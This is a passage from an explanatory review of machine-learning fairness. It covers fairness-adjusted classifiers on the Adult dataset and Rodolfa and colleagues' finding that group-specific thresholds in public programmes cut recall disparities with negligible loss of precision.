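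Cruz and colleagues used Adult in a further test, but with the task reversed. The classifier had to identify people earning 50,000 dollars or less for an imaginary assistance programme, and to reach half of them. FB-auto raised the ratio of men's and women's true positive rates from 0.54 to 0.91, while the share of selected people who had low incomes fell from 99.0 to 91.6 per cent. These results also leave the demographic parity gap unknown.

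### Adjusting thresholds in public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three came from work with government agencies:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California
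- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador

The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, to plan imaginary help for 1,000 projects.

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of people selected who needed help. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, between groups such as white and non-white people. They then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. To imitate real use, they chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

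Before the adjustment, recall was 50 per cent higher for white people in the jail programme, and the disparity reached 250 per cent in the student programme. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases. None of these changes was statistically significant. That alone would be weak evidence, since there were few time periods to compare, but the changes were also small.

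One reason may be that the adjustment mostly swaps people near the cut-off, where changing a prediction has little effect on accuracy. If a programme with 500 places swaps 50 people whose average chance of needing help is 45 per cent for 50 whose average chance is 40 per cent, its precision falls by only half a percentage point.

The study gives less support for tuning alone. In the jail programme, Rodolfa and colleagues plotted many model types and hyperparameters, and every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing among them would not have been enough. Selecting the most accurate model and then adjusting its thresholds worked as well as considering fairness when selecting the model. This favours adjusting thresholds where the law allows group membership to affect individual decisions. The law may allow this for some public services, but it does not for US hiring tests.

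These small losses also don't carry over to demographic parity on Adult. A perfect predictor already has equal recall across groups, but it would have to misclassify 6.5 per cent of people to reach parity on Adult. The programmes also fixed the number of people selected, so a model could not narrow its disparity by selecting fewer, whereas models in the searches over small networks on Adult could.
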